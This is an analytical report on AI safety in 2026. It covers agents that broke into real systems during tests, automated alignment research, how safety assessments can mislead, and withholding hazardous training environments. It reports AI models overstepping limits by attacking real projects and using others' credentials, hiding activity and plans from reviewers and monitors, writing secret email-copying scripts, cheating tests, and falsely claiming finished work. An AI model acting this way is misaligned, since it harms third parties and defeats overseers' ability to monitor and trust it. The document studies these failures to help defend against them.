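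The AISI incident involved more strategy. The model researched the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also considered starting again under a new identity. It was trying to win over people, and they said no. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic from one of its test machines and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

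Mythos 5 had wrongly assumed that the project belonged to the network it was supposed to attack. Anthropic later replayed the incident to see how much this mistake mattered. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model started the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when researchers had first edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. It seems to have concluded from its own progress notes that it was on the right track.

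Poor judgment made these accidents more likely. The Hugging Face agents misjudged how they were being scored, and Anthropic's models misjudged where they were. An AI with better judgment might have caught the error and done no harm. But better judgment wouldn't have been enough, because the Hugging Face agents knew they were breaking the rules, and Mythos 5 carried on after learning that its targets were real. The choice of model also mattered. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the same attack in 0% to 13% of replays.

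### Were the agents after power?

Anthropic found no sign in its three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI thinks its agent acted to complete the task. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes good headlines but obscures the real issues. An agent's goal affects what kind of catastrophe we should expect. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to take over a country, and it should have no interest in other people's computers after the test ends.

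The July agents are a partial exception. Cotra reports that they were often eager to make the whole group more capable, even when this didn't help with their own task. Hundreds of them gained access and tools that would be useful for almost any goal. This may have been a habit from training, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, but an AI can accumulate power without deeply wanting it.

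### Which catastrophes become more likely

Accidents during testing are the clearest case, because they are already happening. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar break-ins by models from Google and Meta. Developers test their most capable models with the safeguards off, give them very hard tasks and sometimes leave a way out of the test environment. A model that is better at hacking but has the same judgment will get further before anyone stops it. So far the damage has been modest, and AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. The same mistake by a model with access to a hospital network or a power company could be far more serious.

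Widespread disruption also becomes more likely, and an AI could cause it without choosing its victims. In the case of Mythos 5's package, one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company the model had never encountered, and the model went on to use that company's credentials. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that loss of control could easily spread to financial markets. Markets suit this kind of AI well because profit can be measured quickly, and an AI could pursue it without understanding how its trades affected everyone else.

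Disruption like this would do most of its damage before people responded. An AI that plans badly would struggle once people disconnected systems and changed credentials, as the agents did when Hugging Face shut them out, so a short, severe crisis is more plausible than a long campaign. It could still kill many people if it reached critical systems, and self-spreading software might not need to adapt.

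A patient, concealed takeover becomes less likely, at least while judgment lags. It requires months of deceiving people who may be suspicious, and success gives little feedback, as with stealth in hacking. The July agents disguised actions in at least 7% of the records METR examined, though all the disguised actions it found were small tests. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made no effort to hide their written reasoning.

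The agents' clumsiness is less reassuring than it looks, because it may reflect their aims more than their abilities. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI is unsure why.

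Weak judgment also affects the AIs that companies use as monitors. METR had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. If people leave monitoring to AIs like this, a hidden AI can avoid detection more easily.

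We can be fairly confident that this kind of AI makes accidents and disruption more likely, since several developers' models have already caused such incidents, though almost always in tests with the safeguards off. We can be much less confident about takeover. We only learn of agents that hide their actions badly, so the record would look much the same if a few had hidden successfully. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as its four, but it was looking for internet access, not long-term plots, and its first search had missed one of the four.

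The reassurance about takeover is also temporary. Cotra said in Asterisk that finding out how well training on games, simulations and other easily collected data carries over to messy real tasks could settle her disagreement with people who expect slower progress. If it carries over well, an AI could go from 80% to 95% accuracy on the decisions a takeover requires before anyone has built better ways to catch it.

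## Whether alignment research is delayed as much

Alignment research has to produce the ways to catch a scheming AI, and AI companies plan to have AIs do more and more of that research. Under Premise 4, the lag in hard-to-verify skills slows safety work less than it slows dangerous AI. But the lag could easily slow alignment research more, because much of that research seems to need judgment that AIs lack.

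Alignment research varies in how much judgment it requires. Some of it has a measurable target. For example, a developer who finds that a model flatters its users can build a test for flattery and try training methods until the model does better. Other work is conceptual, such as deciding whether the flattery test measures anything that matters, and whether forty such results together justify releasing the model.

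Carlsmith puts a third kind, which he calls normal science, between these two. Researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean and settle many of the arguments with more experiments. One of his examples is the finding that training a model to write insecure code leaves it notably misaligned. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Relativity was an enormous conceptual leap, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and unusually convenient to do, since the experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

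### Ten known failures

The best evidence on measurable work is an August 2026 experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents shared their results and code.

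For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%, even though both have an ordinary average of 40%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, banned the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and, for each failure, hid one more benchmark from them.

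On all ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and appeared in almost every comparison on Petri, an audit that tests a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the fixes were far from complete, and in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

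The agents competed against 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, probably because it is hard to get a training method right without trying it. The comparison is better evidence for the division of labour that Chen and colleagues suggest, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what they find.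 An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid their researchers.

They also had a weaker AI improve a stronger successor, which is closer to what companies will need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. The retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent trained the model against Petri itself, so this score is weaker evidence than those from the small-model experiments, where Petri was an independent test.

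Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further RL. A new failure has no benchmark for the agents to aim at. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. An agent with 48 hours can run dozens of half-hour trials but can't finish one that takes three days, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities.

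The study's monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed its proposal. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but the cheating count includes only what another AI caught.

### The test nobody can run

Someone had already built and checked a benchmark for each of the ten failures. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin asks what happens when the only good test is too dangerous to use.

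Tests tend to be either direct or safe. For the reactor's emergency plan, a real accident is the direct test and a simulator is the safe one. Griffin thinks capabilities research has good options in between. Benchmarks are safe and fairly direct, and profit is even more direct. Even the quality of a document on company culture may eventually show up in profit, and the quality of a research idea may show up in benchmark scores. A reckless company could lose money or get sued several times and learn something each time.

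The direct way to test whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is aligned is to release it and see whether it turns on us. If it does, nobody can adjust the training and try again. A safe substitute is to ask human reviewers whether the alignment research looks good, but an AI trained on their answers learns to produce research that looks good, whether or not it is. Griffin claims that capabilities research, by contrast, has safe feedback that developers can use plenty of, even though the research may produce a dangerous system.

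This argument is much stronger for future systems than for current ones. Researchers can find out whether today's models lie to users without building a superintelligence, and the July attack on Hugging Face was a fairly direct test of alignment that the world survived. Griffin considers it a crux whether some alignment tasks give fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. The study of ten failures is the best evidence so far that some do. Petri scores improved along with the benchmark scores, so the benchmarks were measuring more than performance on their own tests. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that stand-ins are useful only when researchers have several different ones.

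All of these stand-ins test models too weak to do much harm, in settings where they couldn't do much harm anyway. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Deciding how far results from weak models apply to stronger ones takes conceptual work that can't be done with a benchmark.

### How a safety assessment could mislead without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could end in disaster even if no AI is trying to cause one. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the safety research on the next, with people delegating more of it each time. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

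They are concerned that the research will look convincing but contain errors nobody has noticed, leading the company to confidently release a dangerous model. They set aside the possibilities that the AIs sabotage the research or that everyone knows they haven't found a solution.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one reliably. In other tasks, people's judgment is systematically wrong, so asking more people doesn't help. The paper puts three parts of alignment research in this second group: judging what a stand-in shows about the real thing, combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and deciding which lines of research are worth pursuing. Tasks that look checkable also involve judgments like these. An agent looking for a model's weaknesses has to decide which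 behaviours to test, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

Human scientists have always made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. They corrected the mistake because experiments kept contradicting it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been worse at correcting their mistakes. In alignment research, a mistake might not be exposed until it causes a catastrophe.

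Errors in AI-written research could be harder to catch than errors in human research, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 papers in 100 contain an obvious error and another 10 contain a subtle one that reviewers always miss. Reviewers reject the papers with obvious errors and give full marks to those with subtle ones, so the model learns to avoid only the obvious errors. Reviewers then find no errors, but 10 papers in 100 still contain one, and the share of errors they catch has fallen from half to none.

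AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name containing the word "scheming", which would show the model that it is being tested. AIs can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and eventually the research may rely on arguments that people can't follow. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those cases are easy to catch because the code doesn't work.

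### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper's results are correct, someone has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

These numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before the research starts. A model that isn't scheming gives a reassuring result 90% of the time, and one that is scheming does so 30% of the time. If the ten reassuring results are independent, each one triples the odds that the model is safe, so together they multiply those odds by 3¹⁰. The chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

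Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in that case a scheming model reassures the researchers just as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring papers is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3^{10}+0.1\times0.9^{10}}{0.9\times0.3^{10}+0.1\times0.9^{10}+0.9^{10}}\approx 9\%$$

A hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%. Splitting the ten papers between two unrelated theories, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, would reduce it to about 1%. So the company needs to know which assumptions its evidence shares, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of them will be unknown. A new model could also learn to manipulate its own training, and every paper that had assumed it couldn't would then fail at once. The company could simplify the calculation by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the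 agent's choice.

People who share training and fashionable ideas have this problem too, but it's probably worse for copies of one model. There is a hint of this in the study of ten failures. About 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents had read the same survey and one another's results, so this isn't a clean measure of how alike separate AI researchers would be. The lack of variety didn't seem to hurt them, since the spread of ideas wasn't correlated with their scores. Variety would matter much more in a safety assessment, where the value of a tenth paper depends on how much it differs from the other nine.

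### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A detective considers whether Bob's alibi is detailed and consistent, and also whether Bob could have made up such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Most readers of a string theory textbook can't judge the physics, but they can learn something from the authors' reputation and the peer review.

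The two kinds of judgment can make up for each other's weaknesses. Reviewers who miss subtle errors in alignment research might still find out whether the AI that wrote it tends to make them. One method is to study how a model's behaviour generalises. Developers could train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, where they know the answers, and use the result to predict how far to trust it at difficulty 3. Another is to look inside the model for signs of deception.

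Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the first method will be enough. Suppose developers can't tell whether an AI is good at designing honesty tests, so they train it to predict the results of existing ones. It learns what those tests measure, so the training is only as good as the tests. The physics example has a similar problem. An AI that aims for correct answers and one that aims for answers its reviewers like will behave the same at difficulties 1 and 2 if the reviewers judge those answers correctly, but differently at difficulty 3, where nobody can check.

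Developers could also use AIs to help people judge the output. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue over whether a piece of research is flawed and a person decides who is right, ideally by examining one decisive step. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary gig workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with the help of debates. Bowkis and colleagues say that some of the smaller steps would still need judgment, and that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine steps whose uncertainties are related.

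Both sides nevertheless propose much the same experiment. Researchers give non-specialists AI help with a question that specialists can answer, and see whether they reach the specialists' answer. Carlsmith's version uses string theory results that developers have kept out of the AI's training data. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether AI helps people find them. Because these experiments have known answers, automated researchers could run a great many of them. Progress on this measurable research would help people evaluate conceptual work, which is the best reason to expect the delay there to shrink. This assumes that methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions whose answers nobody knows, and that the AIs aren't scheming, since a scheming AI could tamper with the evidence about how it generalises.

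Customers will pay for some of this, as Carlsmith expects, but mostly for evaluation that is good enough for work where mistakes come to light and people can recover from them. A drug company that believes a flawed AI analysis will probably discover the error in a clinical trial. A safety assessment for a very powerful model may have no such trial, so alignment researchers will probably have to pay for the evaluation most specific to safety themselves.

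### Choosing the questions

Better evaluation helps only after someone has asked a question precise enough to answer. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that most of his team's research is stuck looking for such questions. Three of the team's five lines of research had explicitly not found the right ones. His planning note from March divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

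| Work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| Making a vague worry precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles people's output, with no big change within 18 months |
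| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

An AI can offer twenty ways to make a worry precise, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the original worry. He expects people who choose well to become more valuable as experiments become easier to run, and he recommends that funders stop paying mainly for implementation.

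Africa says that there is little numerical evidence about the skill of making worries precise, and that he knew of no good benchmark for it. His forecast relies largely on conversations with people at AI companies and on his own team's experience. Eight months later, METR reported that models' designs for new AI evaluations weren't useful, which fits his view. His view of mathematics may have been less accurate. He tentatively expected automation of well-specified theoretical work to trail automation of experimental work by 6 to 12 months. When he wrote, the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. This doesn't refute his main claim, since those problems come already stated, but it is a reason to distrust confident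 forecasts that AI will remain slow to improve at some skill. Africa says that better ways to check claims about alignment or a sudden general improvement in reasoning could prove him wrong.

One result from the study of ten failures seems to contradict him. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen the failures, models and benchmarks, so the agents were only choosing methods. The experiment didn't test whether an AI can pick a failure that matters and work out how to measure it.

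### Delayed more, equally or less?

The lag probably delays work on known, measurable failures less than it delays most dangers. That helps most against misuse. Criminals use jailbreaks, one of the ten failures, to get forbidden help from a company's model. Agents can look for better defences around the clock, while someone trying to make a biological weapon still has to wait for cells to grow. These defences don't help with open-weight models, because users can strip out the refusals.

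Alignment research that resembles normal science is probably delayed about as much as capabilities research, since both require researchers to choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI gains the taste to do one, it should be able to do much of the other. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this kind of alignment research is most of what people need to build AIs that can match the best human alignment researchers. If he is right, alignment research could roughly keep up with capabilities research for a while.

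Conceptual work seems likely to be delayed more, and a company can't produce a sound safety assessment without it. Suppose AI does all other alignment research ten times faster and leaves judgment at human speed. For alignment research to match the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, judgment could make up at most about 47% of the original work. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably grows as models become more capable, because their research becomes harder to follow and there are more ways for them to be misaligned.

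Premise 4 probably fails where the danger is a misaligned AI and arises through faster AI research or hacking, because developers can safely get plenty of feedback on both. The case for this rests mostly on reasons and examples from Bowkis and colleagues, not measurements, and the best experiment points the other way, though it covers only the easier part of alignment research. The comparison is closer for an AI that needs strategic judgment to seize power, because Carlsmith expects such an AI to be capable of excellent alignment research too. In that case, the delay that matters would come from people being unable to tell whether the research was any good.

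An experiment on safety assessments would help settle this. Researchers could give non-specialists a set of papers, some of which depend on the same hidden false assumption, and ask them to estimate the probability of a conclusion that specialists have already tested. If AI help brought their estimates close to the truth, even where the hidden assumption was present, we would have much less reason to think that alignment has to fall behind.

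## Declining to build training environments for hazardous skills

Developers who can't speed up alignment research could try to slow the growth of dangerous skills instead. If a skill improves mainly where somebody has built a verifier for it, a company can hold back a dangerous skill by not building one. Models would still learn to fix software bugs, but nobody would train them to break into networks or design viruses. This would disrupt AI development much less than a pause, because other work could continue. It won't work if the dangerous skill emerges from ordinary training, as offensive cyber skills largely seem to have done.

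### What a developer would withhold

ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, illustrates what goes into a good verifier. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's builders divided an attack into 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Programs check all 16, with no human or AI judge, and repeat the hardest checks with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so a memorised answer fails.

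ExploitBench is a test, but a developer could turn it into a training environment by using its scores as rewards. The model would then earn partial credit for each ability it reached.

A company that wanted to withhold the skill would decline to build or buy graders like this and the simulated targets used with them. It would also decline to pay for expert data, such as records of professional hackers at work or virologists' explanations of why experiments failed. But it would still need to test whether the skill had stayed low, and a good test provides most of what a training environment needs. Outsiders could hold the tests instead. Irregular already keeps the scenarios in its CyScenarioBench private, though it does this to stop models from seeing them in advance.

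Other tests are public, such as Anthropic's SCONE-bench, in which a model tries to steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The score is the amount of simulated money the model takes, so it can separate attempts that differ only slightly. Claude Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million from 12 contracts, about 75% more than the next best model. Anthropic has published the test's software and data, so any developer can download most of a training environment for this skill.

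### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

The main objection to the proposal is that hazardous skills come from general training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed about as well in AISI's tests, and that AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvement.

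Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, and it's not obvious what counts as a security task. Programmers fix security holes as part of their ordinary work, so a large collection of coding environments will probably include security tasks. A model that learns why a program crashes has also learned something about the lowest steps of ExploitBench. This strengthens the objection, because if ordinary coding environments also teach hacking, withholding the ones labelled "cyber" won't achieve much.

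Anthropic has tried to limit cyber skill in its widely released models. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", as ITPro quotes the company. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its general ability had improved. That may be a modest success, but we'd need to compare it with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts to be sure. The reduction didn't cover every kind of attack. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models that could exploit one particular SCONE-bench contract.

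Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Flaws in Firefox 147, complete attacks in 250 tries | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source software, share of targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
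| Open-source software, complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, share of multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Leaving out cyber training didn't stop the skill from improving. Complete attacks on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 between two models that Anthropic didn't train on cyber.

Declining to build cyber training environments may have slowed the development of some dangerous skills. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into working attacks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi attributes this partly to the missing cyber training and suspects that the model's size matters too. Size or general ability could explain much of the gap, because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says had no security training either, was also far ahead of the Opus models of its time. A cleaner experiment would take one partly trained model, continue its training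 with and without cyber environments, and compare the results.

The difference also disappeared in AISI's simulated networks. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar range with some basic defences, which no model had solved, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. However, it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Breaking into a network with ordinary weaknesses, such as old software and reused passwords, may not require the kind of attack-building that Opus 5 is weaker at.

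Even where dedicated training helps, withholding it might delay a skill by only a fixed amount of time. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task a model can do doubles every 4.7 months. If dedicated training would triple that length, general progress would achieve the same gain in about seven and a half months (4.7 × log₂ 3). The delay would stay the same however long the company abstained, unless dedicated training also made the skill grow faster.

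Hacking is probably the worst case for the proposal because it has so much in common with programming, the skill companies train hardest. Withholding should work better for skills that ordinary training rarely exercises. Evading a watchful security team is a good candidate, since Irregular found almost no improvement in it between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while other attack skills improved. A grader that rewards a model for going unnoticed also has fewer peaceful uses than one that rewards finding flaws. Persuasion is less clear, because Hackenburg and colleagues' verifier helped lightly trained models much more than those that companies had already trained heavily.

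### What companies are building for defenders

AI companies have mostly let cyber skill grow and tried to control who can use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block cyber and biology tasks. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The first of these partners came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced in April with companies including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's newer models.

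OpenAI has announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and released it privately to partners for security testing. OpenAI also says it requires its strictest security for any work involving "Astra or cyber models". A "cyber" model may have had extra training in hacking, or it may just refuse fewer requests. Only the extra training would involve the environments that the proposal would withhold.

Companies that make cyber tests could also supply training environments. Irregular built CyScenarioBench from real incidents. The benchmark's simulated networks have working defences and employees who vary in how alert they are to attacks. Bugcrowd helped build ExploitBench. Both are tests, but AI companies already buy training environments for other skills from start-ups, as Barber and Denain found. A firm that hands over a simulated network for testing can't easily tell whether the customer also trains on it.

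People who favor building such environments for defense expect attackers to get the skill anyway. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If so, a company that withholds the skill mostly weakens the defenders who would have used its model. Defenders also need to build working attacks to learn which of many reported vulnerabilities matter.

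This argument is strong for finding and repairing flaws and weaker for other skills. Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5 draw roughly that line. By default, the model can search source code for flaws but can't build attacks. It also can't search compiled programs without their source code, which attackers do more often than defenders. Verified security professionals can apply for exemptions. A company could draw the same line in training by rewarding a model for finding a flaw and writing a repair that stops the program from crashing, and by building no grader for complete attacks. Opus 5 suggests that attack-building would improve anyway, but perhaps a little later than finding and repairing, which is the order defenders would want.

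### Filtering biology out of the training data

Withholding environments keeps a model from practising hazardous skills. Developers can also limit what it knows by removing dangerous text from its pretraining data. This suits biology better than cyber, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialised papers, whereas knowledge useful for hacking is spread through ordinary code.

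*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an August 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The researchers used a classifier to find harmful documents, then trained new models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance, without a significant loss on ordinary tasks. The effect was small and the model knew little to begin with, so it's hard to say what the same filter would do to a much larger model.

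Anyone with the weights of an open model can try to train missing knowledge back into it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats, then tried to restore that knowledge by retraining the models on text about it. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Many earlier safeguards failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering didn't measurably harm unrelated abilities.

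But the filtered models could still use dangerous information provided to them, for example through a search tool. Most AI agents can search, so filtering protects best when the information is also hard to find. The models were also small, and a more capable model might use the remaining general biology to work out some of what the filter removed.

A filter on biological sequences proved easier to undo. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained it on sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses. It recovered a weak ability to make predictions about a virus it had not been trained on, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

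Filtering dangerous text out of training data resists tampering better than withholding training environments would. To restore the filtered knowledge, someone has to collect the dangerous text and retrain the model on a lot of it. If a developer withholds cyber practice from an open-weight model, others can start training it on public tests. But filtering also removes literature that is useful for vaccines. Anthropic promotes Opus 5 to biologists and chemists, so a filter that removed too much would damage a product it sells.

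### The pause in August 2026

Anthropic switched off some hazardous training environments in 2026 to contain its agents, not to withhold a skill. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause followed the three break-ins the company disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to spot a model probing or trying to escape its environment. Anthropic had to design the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed off until people could review them by hand.

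The models were due to return to these environments once they were safer. OpenAI similarly paused many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models until it could move them to more secure systems.

Anthropic's earlier work on its environments is more useful to the proposal because it shows what controlling them takes. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, required every environment to follow a common specification, and made each repaired one pass a new review before returning to training. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A company could use the same review to exclude environments that teach a hazardous skill. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms,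 and flawed environments stayed in training too long.

Excluding environments by subject would also miss some dangers, because an environment with a harmless subject can still teach a model to do harmful things for a high score. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

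### What collective restraint would need

A single company that declines to build these environments seems to lose fairly little performance on ordinary work. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, which had no cyber training, beat every other model on several coding and office benchmarks. But Anthropic could still offer Mythos 5 to security customers. A company without such an alternative would lose those customers to rivals, so lasting restraint probably needs an agreement.

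The companies would first have to agree on which skills count as hazardous. A ban on all cyber training would be too broad, because it would rule out training models to fix security holes. A narrower rule could cover graders that reward unauthorised access or evading defenders. In persuasion, a rule against rewarding changes in political opinion would still allow a shop to train a model on sales, and some of that skill would probably carry over to politics. In biology, companies could more easily rule out training models to make viruses more dangerous, although the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report all involved research that could also have had medical uses.

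Outsiders would also have to check that companies kept to the agreement. An environment is software, so a company can hide one far more easily than a data centre. An inspector could examine a list of certified environments like Anthropic's, but would need to know that the list was complete. Testing finished models wouldn't settle whether a company had broken the agreement. An inspector who saw complete attacks rise from 2 to 99 between one model and the next would reasonably suspect secret training, but Anthropic says this rise happened without any.

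Anthropic wants the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". That would cover the speed of AI development as a whole, but an agreement about particular skills could be much narrower. Either would need care to comply with competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing not to offer a product.

Open-weight developers would also have to join, since their models trail the best closed ones on cyber by only 4 to 7 months. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with enough computing power can add the training that an agreement ruled out. If Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview, that training may be unnecessary, because an open-weight model that is good enough at programming will already be good at hacking.
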